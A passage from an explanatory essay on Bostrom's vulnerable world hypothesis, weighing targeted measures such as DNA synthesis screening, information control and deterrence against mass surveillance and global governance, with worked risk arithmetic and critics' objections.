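When the total risk is small, shortening the gap lowers it by roughly the monthly risk multiplied by the number of months removed. With a monthly risk of 0.5 per cent and a gap of 60 months, the total risk is about 26 per cent. Delaying the weapon by one month, while the defence stays on schedule, lowers it by about 0.37 percentage points. The reduction is less than 0.5 points because the disaster might already have happened during the other 59 months. Delaying the weapon by a year and bringing the defence forward by a year would cut the total risk to about 17 per cent.

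A delay also gives institutions time to improve, but it could make matters worse if institutions are deteriorating or if only careful researchers slow down.

It can be hard to tell which technologies to slow. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, pointed out in 1980 that a technology is easiest to steer when it is new, which is also when people know least about its effects. The choice is especially hard for technologies that can both cause harm and protect against it, such as faster DNA synthesis.

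Bostrom cautions that changing the order of inventions is not enough if the protective technology is much harder to develop than the destructive one, or if attack keeps its advantage however far technology advances. In those cases, delaying the destructive technology only postpones the danger.

### Who would pay for protection?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a related program in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He calls it *d/acc*, where "acc" stands for "acceleration" and the "d" can mean "defensive", "decentralized" or "differential". He wants people to build technologies that favor defense, such as systems that clean indoor air, better vaccines and software that is harder to hack.

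Buterin worries about concentrated power as well as dangerous inventions, so he prefers protections that work without a central authority. An air filter, for example, removes germs even if the police don't know who released them. His d/acc approach therefore appeals to people who accept that the world may be vulnerable but fear Bostrom's more drastic remedies. It offers much less against a Type-2a or Type-2b danger for which no technical defence exists.

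Somebody also has to pay for the protection. Nielsen writes that Buterin wants markets to reward defensive technology, but that neither Buterin nor Bostrom has explained how to make them do so. Safety is often a *public good*: people benefit from it even if they haven't paid. If an office installs filters and prevents an outbreak, its neighbors stay healthy for free. Companies therefore sell less protection than society needs.

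Nielsen suggests new financial instruments, or a tax on technologies that harm others, which economists call a Pigouvian tax. He wonders about an "AI danger tax", and suggests that companies could also pay for harm done with models they release openly. He admits that such models may bring large benefits to people who never pay for them, and that future harms are harder to tax than present ones.

A tax on risk is hardest to set for rare catastrophes. Suppose a product has a one in a million chance each year of killing 1.2 billion people. That is 1,200 expected deaths a year, so at $1 million per death the tax would be $1.2 billion a year. If the true chance is one in 100 million, the right tax is only $12 million. Nobody can estimate most such risks to within a factor of 100, so the tax would be largely a guess. But even a crude tax might be better than charging nothing, as happens now.

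### Withholding dangerous knowledge

An *information hazard* is a risk that comes from spreading true information, such as a recipe for a weapon. Governments already have some power to suppress such information. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, whoever thought of it. Most secrecy rules, however, were written to protect military and intelligence secrets rather than to control dangerous science.

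Secrecy is difficult even among people who want the best for everyone. Suppose 50 laboratories know a dangerous result, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that publication would do more good than harm. The chance that at least one publishes is

1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

This is the *unilateralist's curse*, in which the most optimistic laboratory decides for all the others. The arithmetic is the same as for the leaks in "easy nukes", but here nobody has to be careless or disloyal.

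In 1979, the magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen bomb after the US government had tried to block publication in court. The article's author, Howard Morland, argued that secrecy let a few experts run the nuclear weapons business without public scrutiny. He had a reasonable point about accountability, but his decision also imposed the risk on everyone who thought it was too high.

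Laboratories could reduce the risk by deciding jointly. If at least two of the 50 had to favour publication, the chance of publication would fall from 64 to 26 per cent. If at least five had to, it would fall to about 0.3 per cent. The committee that reviewed American papers on fission in 1940 made such decisions jointly, and it succeeded where Szilard's earlier campaign had failed. But a committee can also suppress results that would have helped people build defences or spot mistakes.

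If one journal rejects a paper, its author can try another or post it online. Bostrom adds that a public argument about whether to publish bird flu research may have drawn more attention to it than publication would have. Since others can also rediscover a suppressed finding, he regards censorship as "at best a stopgap".

### Restricting materials: the case of synthetic DNA

Restricting ingredients has worked well for real nuclear weapons but would fail in the "easy nukes" scenario. Synthetic DNA lies between these extremes. Laboratories order it from specialist companies, which can check the sequence and the customer before shipping the order.

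The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, compared DNA synthesis with more than 200 other points where someone might stop a biological attack, and found none as promising. Its report *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) notes that nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. Companies therefore see little risk in skipping screening, which costs them money and mostly benefits others. One British analysis estimated that mandatory screening would bring society £3.50 for every £1 spent.

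For years, American companies screened DNA orders voluntarily. In 2024, the US government made screening a condition of federal research funding, and on 5 November 2026 it issued a stricter replacement. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) with a verified system, and keep records for eight years. Laboratory machines that make DNA must block jobs that the system hasn't approved. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

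Other governments have done less so far, as Mehta and Hopkins (2026) describe in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*.

| Place | Rule | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federally funded researchers must use certified suppliers | Takes full effect in October 2027 |
| European Union | Would bind every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA there, with fines of up to 5 per cent of global revenue | Proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 |
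| New Zealand | Would bind private suppliers | Bill stalled over its provisions on genetic modification |
| United Kingdom | Guidance for suppliers and customers | Voluntary |
| China | No national rule | Some large companies screen voluntarily |

The American policy leaves out researchers without federal money, who do an estimated 25 per cent of the country's research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Bills in both houses of Congress could close this gap. The heads of several leading AI companies and of American DNA manufacturers have called for a law in an open letter, FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

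The policy has other gaps. The biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall points out that it covers only newly sold machines (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, in Chinese). She also notes that pathogens can be modified without synthetic DNA. The agency that has to write the standards may not get enough money to do so.

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known nucleic acid suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening, though others may screen without advertising it. Even suppliers that screen can miss worrying orders. The paper cites a test in which 36 of 38 suppliers sent worrying material to a fictitious organization that had no laboratory. IFP says the test's methods were hotly debated, but that unpublished studies support its general conclusion.

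American rules can affect suppliers in other countries, because the United States buys about 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. This partly answers Nielsen's question, since a large buyer can make safety profitable by buying only from safe suppliers.

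#### Is partial coverage enough?

IFP argues that suppliers' checks still help when one supplier is careless. In its model, screening by 10 or 20 per cent of suppliers achieves almost nothing, but protection improves quickly once coverage passes 50 or 60 per cent. IFP therefore aims for more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen, and for 90 per cent of suppliers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

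This depends on attackers not knowing which suppliers screen, so IFP opposes public lists of those that do. But under the new American policy, the government will publish a list of certified suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Honest researchers need to know where they may buy, which conflicts with keeping that information from attackers. A law that covered every supplier would largely remove the conflict within the United States.

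The 80 per cent target is also hard to meet. About 33 per cent of the companies that make gene-length DNA are in China, 25 per cent in the United States and 11 per cent in the European Union. Even if every company in all three complied, that would cover only 69 per cent of the companies.

Suppose the world met the target and suppliers that screen caught 90 per cent of dangerous orders. An attacker who chose a supplier at random and tried once would have a 28 per cent chance of getting through. If ten attackers did this, the chance that all of them would fail is less than 4 per cent. Screening at that level would not be nearly enough in "bio-doom", where one success is fatal. The calculation is too pessimistic about real attacks, though, because it leaves out people whom screening deters and people who get the DNA but can't use it. IFP wants screening mainly to buy time for vaccines and other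 defences, and screening is much better suited to that than to permanent protection.

### Screening people, deterring them and assessing risk

Employers can also check the people who work with dangerous materials. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans, and the FBI later concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had sent them. American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens now have to vet staff who have access to them. Bostrom argues that a dangerous person can still look for work in a country with laxer rules, and that the checks focus on access to samples when information increasingly matters more.

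Vetting works best soon after a discovery, while few people can use it. If only 1,000 laboratory workers could use a new technique, vetting might keep out 80 per cent of the dangerous ones. If a million outsiders later learned the technique, and the same proportion of them were dangerous, keeping out those workers would reduce the number of dangerous people with access by less than 0.1 per cent.

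The threat of punishment cannot stop the apocalyptic residual, but it may deter other attackers. IFP's best evidence for deterrence comes from LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helped police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which ones. But car thieves want money and fear prison. Someone willing to die may be harder to deter, though they might still abandon a plan that seemed likely to fail.

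Risk assessment is the main protection against Type-0 dangers, since people can't take precautions against a danger they don't suspect. It could also help with Type-1 dangers. Ethics committees usually consider risks to laboratory workers, animals and volunteers, and Bostrom would have them also ask whether the findings could let less skilled people make a weapon. But one cautious government does little to solve a Type-2a problem while its rivals continue, as supporters of a coordinated slowdown in AI also argue.

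### What remains uncovered

The table compares how much each measure could do against each type of vulnerability.

| Measure | Type-1 | Type-2a | Type-2b | Type-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgo research | Strong if few laboratories could make the discovery | Weak, because rivals want the power | Weak, because people want the benefits | Strong, but only if someone suspects the danger |
| Slow danger, speed protection | Strong if a defence is possible | Some help, for example from better inspection | Strong if it produces cheap substitutes | Some help, if it buys time for study |
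| Withhold information | Delays attackers | Delays rivals | Little help | May hide errors from reviewers |
| Restrict materials | Strong if an ingredient is scarce | Mainly hinders weaker states | Strong if there are few producers, as with CFCs | Little help |
| Screen people | Strong at first, then weak | Little help | Little help | Little help |
| Deter | Weak against the apocalyptic residual | Strong if retaliation is certain | Strong if governments agree to impose penalties | No help |
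| Assess risk | Helps only if it leads to another measure | Weak without an agreement | Weak without an agreement | The main protection |

Bostrom recommends starting with measures like these because they are easier to achieve than a new world order. But he warns that they protect only against "special subsets of scenarios", and perhaps only temporarily.

A defender of targeted measures can reply that civilization needs protection only from the black balls it will actually draw. If these come mainly from a few fields, such as biotechnology, governments could concentrate on those fields. Ćirković intends his map of possible technologies to add to Bostrom's policies, not replace them, but a good map would strengthen this reply by showing which fields to concentrate on.

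Several imperfect measures can also add up to good protection. Zakaria and colleagues compare them to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. If three independent measures each stopped 70 per cent of attacks, fewer than 3 per cent would get past all three. But this works only for dangers the measures were designed to meet, so three layers of protection against engineered viruses would not help prevent a safe first strike.

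The reply therefore depends on how many black balls are within reach. If targeted measures could handle 80 per cent of possible black balls, they would have an 80 per cent chance of handling a single one, but only about a 33 per cent chance of handling all of five unrelated ones.

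## Weighing surveillance and global governance

Targeted measures protect against only some dangers. Bostrom argues that general protection requires both very effective preventive policing and strong global governance.

Bostrom reaches this conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. Another reason for it is that surveillance and global governance act on what people and governments do, whatever technology they use. A police force that could see what everyone was doing could stop someone making a bomb or a virus, and an institution that could compel every state could forbid any weapon.

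| Type | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | The main remedy | Essential if some states would not police their own people |
| Type-2a | Little help, and might make wars worse | The main remedy |
| Type-2b | Essential only if punishment afterwards would come too late, as with the "runaway mob" | The main remedy |
| Type-0 | Little help | Some help, if it stops less careful countries from repeating a dangerous experiment |

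Protecting against a homemade pathogen would require both surveillance and global governance, because some governments might refuse to monitor their citizens on grounds of personal freedom or a constitutional right to privacy. Bostrom compares such a state, however well run, to a failed state that gives pirates and terrorists a safe haven. If each of the world's roughly 200 governments had an independent 99 per cent chance of setting up an adequate system, the chance of all of them doing so would be only about 13 per cent.

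Bostrom claims that the two remedies together would stabilize "most vulnerabilities". He also accepts that they could backfire. For example, leaders with much more power over their people might be more prone to the foolish decisions that lead to Type-0 disasters.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates very intensive policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch any inmate. In Bostrom's scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs classify what the wearer is doing and which objects are nearby.

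If something looks suspicious, the program sends the recording to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches it. The officer can ask the wearer to explain or show more, or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take off the tag only where there are enough other sensors, as in most buildings and cars. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Other programs and people watch the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers what else rulers could do with such a system.

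Bostrom suggests that the annual cost of surveillance might fall to about $140 per person. For 8.2 billion people, that is about $1.15 trillion, or 0.9 per cent of world output of $126 trillion. He thinks the system could pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. But the $140 is an assumption about future prices, and it comes to only 38 cents a day for recording and interpreting everything a person does. A country with an output of $1,000 per person would have to spend 14 per cent of it on the system, so richer countries would probably have to pay for much of the surveillance in poorer ones.

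Cheaper AI makes the assumption more plausible. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* points out that widespread access to AI allows much more recording and processing, and much more sophisticated interpretation. The cost of the human officers depends on how often the programs raise false alarms. Suppose an officer needs five minutes to check an alarm and works eight hours a day. One false alarm per wearer per year would require about 234,000 officers on duty each day, and one per wearer per day would require 85 million. Paying each of those 85 million the world's average output per person, about $15,400, would cost $1.3 trillion, more than the whole budget.

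Whether the officers could stop an attack depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are and how much they resemble innocent activity. In "easy nukes", someone who puts a piece of metal between two sheets of glass might be repairing a lamp, and the officers would have little time to find out. They would have many more chances to discover a plot that required a year of laboratory work. If the system had a 1 per cent chance of detecting a plot on any given day, it would detect about 97 per cent of plots that took a year.

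Even that might not be enough, because in "moderately easy bio-doom" it takes only one undetected team to end civilization. If 1,640 teams were at work, about 42 would finish unnoticed at a 1 per cent chance of detection per day, and about one would at 2 per cent.

### A hundred innocent people for every plotter

Governments might also detain people who had not yet done anything. Bostrom imagines a policy of detaining anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He expects that after nuclear explosions in a few great cities, the public would strongly support detaining a hundred innocent people for every real plotter if this would prevent another attack.

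If one person in a million is dangerous, there are 8,200 dangerous people in the world. To wrongly identify no more than a hundred innocent people for each of them, or 820,000 in total, the method of picking out plotters would have to be right about 99.99 per cent of innocent people. The table shows what happens if it is less accurate, assuming that it still catches all 8,200 plotters.

| Share of innocent people wrongly detained | Innocent people detained | Innocent people per plotter |
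|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82 million | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 8.2 million | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 820,000 | 100 |
| 0.001% | 82,000 | 10 |

When plotters are extremely rare, even a small error rate produces far more false suspects than real ones. This is the *base-rate problem*. If governments worldwide imprisoned everyone flagged by a method that correctly cleared 99 per cent of innocent people, they would imprison more innocent people than live in most countries.

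The fewer people there are plotting a catastrophe, the more innocent people would be detained for each plotter. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay that criticizes the step from Bostrom's hypothesis to worldwide surveillance, argues that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. If only 82 people did, a method with an error rate of 0.01 per cent would detain 10,000 innocent people for each of them. Having so few plotters would reduce the danger, but it would also make mass detention much harder to justify.

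In a world of "easy nukes", detaining innocent people to stop plotters could still be justified. If each plotter would otherwise kill 150,000 people, detaining a hundred innocent people for every plotter stopped would save 1,500 lives per innocent person detained. But nobody has a method that predicts mass murder nearly this accurately, and one would be very hard to test because past cases are rare.

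Bostrom mentions milder versions, in which governments could make only "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tags, or could keep people under weak suspicion away from dangerous equipment. A wrongly suspected person would then lose some privacy or a job instead of their freedom. The second option would be useless in the "easy nukes" scenario, where the equipment is glass, metal and a battery.

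### Building the system before the threat

Bostrom argues that there may not be time to build the surveillance system after somebody discovers a black ball, so the obvious compromise of waiting until then could fail. A laboratory might publish a paper one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use the result to kill millions. Governments would then have hours or days to respond, but a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build.

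Suppose a system of surveillance and global governance takes ten years to build, people get one year's warning, and after that the risk of devastation is 20 per cent a year until the system is ready. The chance of devastation during the nine unprotected years is 87 per cent. Starting nine years earlier would avoid nearly all of this risk.

International agreements also take a long time to reach. Governments have to explain why an agreement is necessary, answer objections, negotiate the details and set up institutions. By the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. Some vulnerabilities might never become clear enough to persuade everyone, and explaining others would spread dangerous knowledge.

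Bostrom therefore considers building the surveillance system in advance but leaving most of its powers unused. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", a system ready for a tyrant to use. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warns about cameras in every home that the police could switch on only with a warrant. Officials might obey the law for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove and would give great power to any later government that panicked or meant harm.

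The longer a surveillance system is kept on standby, the more likely it is that somebody will activate it to impose tyranny. If the chance is 1 per cent a year, it adds up to about 40 per cent over 50 years. The system could therefore bring tyranny long before the danger it was built for arrives, or even if that danger never does.

Bostrom's best answer is that doing nothing also risks tyranny. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a terrible attack would lead governments to build a surveillance system in a panic, and a 50 per cent chance that such a system would end in tyranny. The total risk is then 20 per cent. A careful system built in calmer times with a 10 per cent risk would halve this, but only if it replaced the one built in a panic. Bostrom notes that even a well-run system might inspire others to build systems without the same democratic safeguards.

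### Could safeguards prevent abuse?

One safeguard Bostrom suggests is *structured transparency*, which means designing a surveillance system so that each official learns only what they legitimately need to know. Several independent bodies would have to agree before the system could operate, and software would remove names and other irrelevant details.

Requiring more bodies to agree makes abuse harder but also makes the system more likely to fail in an emergency. Suppose five independent bodies each hold a key, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to abuse the system and a 5 per cent chance of failing to approve a justified search in time.

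| Keys required | Chance that enough keyholders would abuse the system | Chance that a justified search fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | 1 in 3.2 million |
| Any three of five | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| All five | 1 in 100,000 | 23% |

Requiring three keys does well on both counts. However, the calculation assumes that the five bodies are independent, and a government that wanted to abuse the system would try to control them all. If there were a 5 per cent chance of a government succeeding in this, the risk of abuse would be at least 5 per cent under any of the three rules.

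A private company can sometimes limit government surveillance by refusing to cooperate. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* mentions that the AI company Anthropic angered the US Department of War by refusing to cross a red line against domestic bulk surveillance. Such a refusal is effective only while the government cannot get what it wants from another supplier.

Nielsen asks whether people could develop "provably beneficial surveillance". Such surveillance would have to detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's, many kinds of privacy, and the freedom to develop most science and technology. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and strong practical safeguards elsewhere.

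He gives two reasons to think this might be possible. First, Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most of the people it watched, yet technology companies and the US National Security Agency seem to have done surprisingly little harm to individuals. Second, most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight and no effective competition, and have rarely divided the work among organizations with different motives. Their designers mainly wanted to protect the regime, so there may be many easy improvements that nobody has tried.

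The comparison with Apple is weaker than it looks, because Apple's customers can buy another phone and courts can punish the company, but nobody could legally refuse a freedom tag. Nielsen also remarks that surveillance is naturally a monopoly, which makes competition hard to add as a safeguard. He cites the messaging app Signal as a service that puts its users first. But Signal protects people by making their messages unreadable to anyone else, including Signal, whereas a system for catching plotters has to see what they are doing.

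Nielsen thinks people should be extremely hesitant to accept the Panopticon and suspects that there are other ways out. His idea is best understood as a research program, since he has not proposed a design. If it succeeded, it would remove much of the case against surveillance, but nobody can count on that yet.

### The Baruch Plan and the limits of disarmament

Surveillance technology is improving quickly, but Bostrom sees no comparable trend towards effective global governance. The history of nuclear weapons shows how hard such governance is to achieve.

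The Baruch Plan of 1946 was the most ambitious attempt to put nuclear technology under international control. The American financier Bernard Baruch presented it to the United Nations on 14 June, opening with a choice "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Lewis-Jones, 2025, *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*). Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, inspect every country and punish violators. No country could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto. In December, ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan never took effect.

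In some ways the circumstances were unusually favorable. Two cities had just been destroyed, the only country with the bomb was offering to give it up, and most of the scientists who had built it supported plans of this kind. But the plan asked Stalin to open his country to inspectors while the United States still had its bombs, so its failure doesn't show that every offer would have failed.

Later disarmament was only partly successful. The number of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 at the peak of the Cold War to roughly 12,000 today, which is still far more than enough to destroy every major city. The last steps are also the hardest, because ten hidden warheads would give a country a monopoly in a world with no others, though they would have made no difference when each superpower had tens of thousands.

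Effective global governance would solve the "safe first strike" problem by ordering every state to dismantle its weapons and inspecting as intrusively as necessary. Bostrom adds that the governing institution could keep some nuclear weapons to deter cheating. That would work, but it would make the institution's character extremely important.

Another explanation for the failure to disarm, proposed by Lewis-Jones, is that the routines of nuclear deterrence give states "ontological security", a stable sense of who they are, which makes them unwilling to give up weapons that endanger them. He recommends repairing relations between the great powers and moving towards "common security". His explanation may be partly right, but the fear of being cheated could explain much of the same behavior.

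Optimists can reply that governments would try harder if the danger were greater. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments sometimes cooperate very well, and Ostrom showed that people can manage shared resources without a central authority. But neither case required states to give up their most powerful weapons. Bostrom thinks relying on fear would be unwise, because a black ball could also give states stronger reasons to cheat than nuclear weapons did.

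### Dominance by one power

For the purposes of Bostrom's hypothesis, one superpower would be enough if it were so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. This is because he defines the problem in terms of whether somebody can reliably stop states from causing a disaster. Consent and legitimacy, however desirable, are separate questions.

A dominant power could act much faster than 200 governments could negotiate. But it would have to be dominant before the emergency, and trying to become dominant could cause the kind of war that global governance is supposed to prevent. A rival that expects to be permanently powerless has more to lose by waiting, so it is more willing to strike first.

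An advantage in weapons may not be enough either. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but it did not impose international control on the Soviet Union. It is unclear whether the country lacked the means or the will, and a dominant power would need both.

### Costs that nobody has thought of yet

Bostrom discusses the drawbacks of his remedies only briefly, because he thinks they are already well known. He writes that surveillance could help despots survive rebellions, let an intolerant majority crush unpopular ways of life, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. A world government could become rigid or lose touch with the public. If a harmful ideology captured it, political progress might end forever, because people could not see a better system elsewhere.

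Hanson objects on Overcoming Bias that Bostrom looks for new benefits of stronger governance but relies on the existing literature for its costs. He argues that a fair analysis of the distant future would look equally hard for costs that nobody has noticed.

Hanson also cites the legal saying "bad cases make bad law", a warning against changing the law because of extreme cases. He worries that planning around unlikely catastrophes is a similar mistake. Some extreme scenarios favor more governance and others favor less, and weighing them against each other may be very hard. He adds that existing institutions seem to handle extreme scenarios especially badly, as in the response to extreme predictions about nanotechnology.

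He suggests that the best lesson may be to make institutions govern better, so that people can have more of the benefits with fewer of the drawbacks. This is sensible, but it would not stop a "bio-doom" attack that came before the improvements were in place.

If a single world government became a tyranny, people would have nowhere to flee, but having one government instead of many does not necessarily raise the expected share of humanity living under tyranny. Suppose any government has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny within a century. The expected share is then 10 per cent whether there is one world government or ten independent states of equal size. All ten states would become tyrannies in only one in 10 billion cases, so people would nearly always have a free state to flee to and an example to follow. Under one world government, there would be a 10 per cent chance that they had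 neither.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* goes further than Hanson and argues that empowering a global government would probably increase existential risk. It could do so if the government ran a dangerous experiment with no rival to object, or if factions fought a civil war for control of it. A government able to stop every attack might also have other priorities. Bostrom's claim is about *effective* governance, which assumes that the government uses its power well, but the critics are right that creating the power does not guarantee this.

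### Whose security?

International relations scholar Sears (2020) argues in *Existential Security* that "national security" is a poor framework for threats to human survival and could make them worse, because each state protects itself. He proposes an "existential security" framework that puts the survival of humankind first.

Ćirković lists Sears among those who have critically discussed Bostrom's proposals, but Sears's proposal supports part of Bostrom's case, since both want to protect humanity as a whole. Sears's argument most weakens the idea of a dominant superpower, which would probably put its own national security first.

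Hobson and Corry criticize both men using *securitization theory*, which holds that calling something a threat to survival is a political act because it justifies measures people would not otherwise accept. They call Bostrom's paper "the most dramatic indication to date" of where an uncritical use of this approach can lead.

The argument depends on a distinction between threats and risks. A threat is a direct and looming danger, such as an army at the border, and emergency measures can end when the danger does. A risk is only a condition that makes future harm possible. Since there are always more such conditions, a government that treats every risk as a threat can extend its emergency powers indefinitely. This concern applies well to a standby Panopticon, because its builders would be guarding against inventions that might not exist.

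Hobson and Corry also ask who would speak for "humanity". They fear that in practice a global security elite would decide, and that the interests of the most powerful states would be treated as everyone's. They point out that people have often committed violence in the name of humanity or civilization.

Bostrom tries to limit this danger by asking only for the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, such as destroying a city. But he adds that the majority should also include domestic stakeholders weighted by their power, which gives Hobson and Corry's suspicion some support. A surveillance system that covers everything can also be used to enforce laws it wasn't built for.

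These critics show clearly what could go wrong, but they do not explain how else to stop a person with a homemade pathogen. If such a weapon existed, people in poor and powerless countries would have at least as much to fear from it as anyone else.

Ćirković also lists *In Defense of Posthuman Vulnerability* (Liedo and Rueda 2021) among the critical discussions of Bostrom's hypothesis, but the paper is mainly about transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology, and mentions the hypothesis in a footnote. Liedo and Rueda argue that complete invulnerability is impossible and undesirable, because depending on each other leads people to care for each other. This is plausible for illness and old age, but people can care for each other without facing a threat of 1.2 billion deaths. Their more useful point is that removing one vulnerability can create another. For example,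 people who relied on a world government to prevent wars would become vulnerable to that government.

### Comparing the two dangers

Bostrom's general reply is that he offers a *pro tanto* reason for stronger policing and governance, one that counts in their favor but that other reasons may outweigh. He says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He also lists benefits unrelated to black balls, such as less crime, fewer wars and lower military spending.

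This answers critics who accuse Bostrom of simply recommending a surveillance state, but not those who think the reason is weak even when considered alone. He also sometimes sounds less neutral, as when he advises anyone able to influence policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes there "may be the only way" to achieve general protection.

Garfinkel describes two outcomes to avoid in *The Future of Surveillance*: surveillance without accountability, and too little surveillance to prevent a disaster. An inequality can show how a choice between them depends on a few judgements. The remedies are worth adopting if

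V × r > t × h + c

The symbols have the following meanings:

- V is the probability that the world is vulnerable during the period under consideration.
- r is how much the remedies would reduce the chance of devastation if it is, beyond what targeted measures would achieve.
- t is how much they would increase the chance of lasting oppression.
- h is how bad lasting oppression would be compared with devastation.
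- c is the certain cost, such as money and lost privacy, on the same scale.

Here are two sets of assumptions that a reasonable person might make.

| | More worried about devastation | More worried about oppression |
|---|---|---|
| V | 30% | 10% |
| r | 60 percentage points | 30 percentage points |
| t | 5 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| h | 1 | 2 |
| c | 1% of the harm of devastation | 1% of the harm of devastation |
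| Benefit, V × r | 18% | 3% |
| Cost, t × h + c | 6% | 21% |
| Adopt the remedies? | Yes | No |

The person in the first column would still adopt the remedies if the added risk of oppression were three times as high. The person in the second column would adopt them only if the probability of a vulnerable world were above 70 per cent.

The value of h is partly a moral judgement. Someone might set it at 2 because survivors can rebuild after a devastating war, whereas a world government with total surveillance might never fall. Someone else might set it well below 1 because people living under oppression are at least alive. Even the sign of t is uncertain. It could be negative if Bostrom is right that a careful system could prevent a worse one. If Ćirković is right that totalitarian surveillance creates more attackers, t would be higher and r lower.

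People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about the remedies. Taking V and r from the first column and the other values from the second gives a benefit of 18 per cent and a cost of 21 per cent. A person with those views would think the world quite likely to be vulnerable but would still narrowly reject both the Panopticon and the world government.
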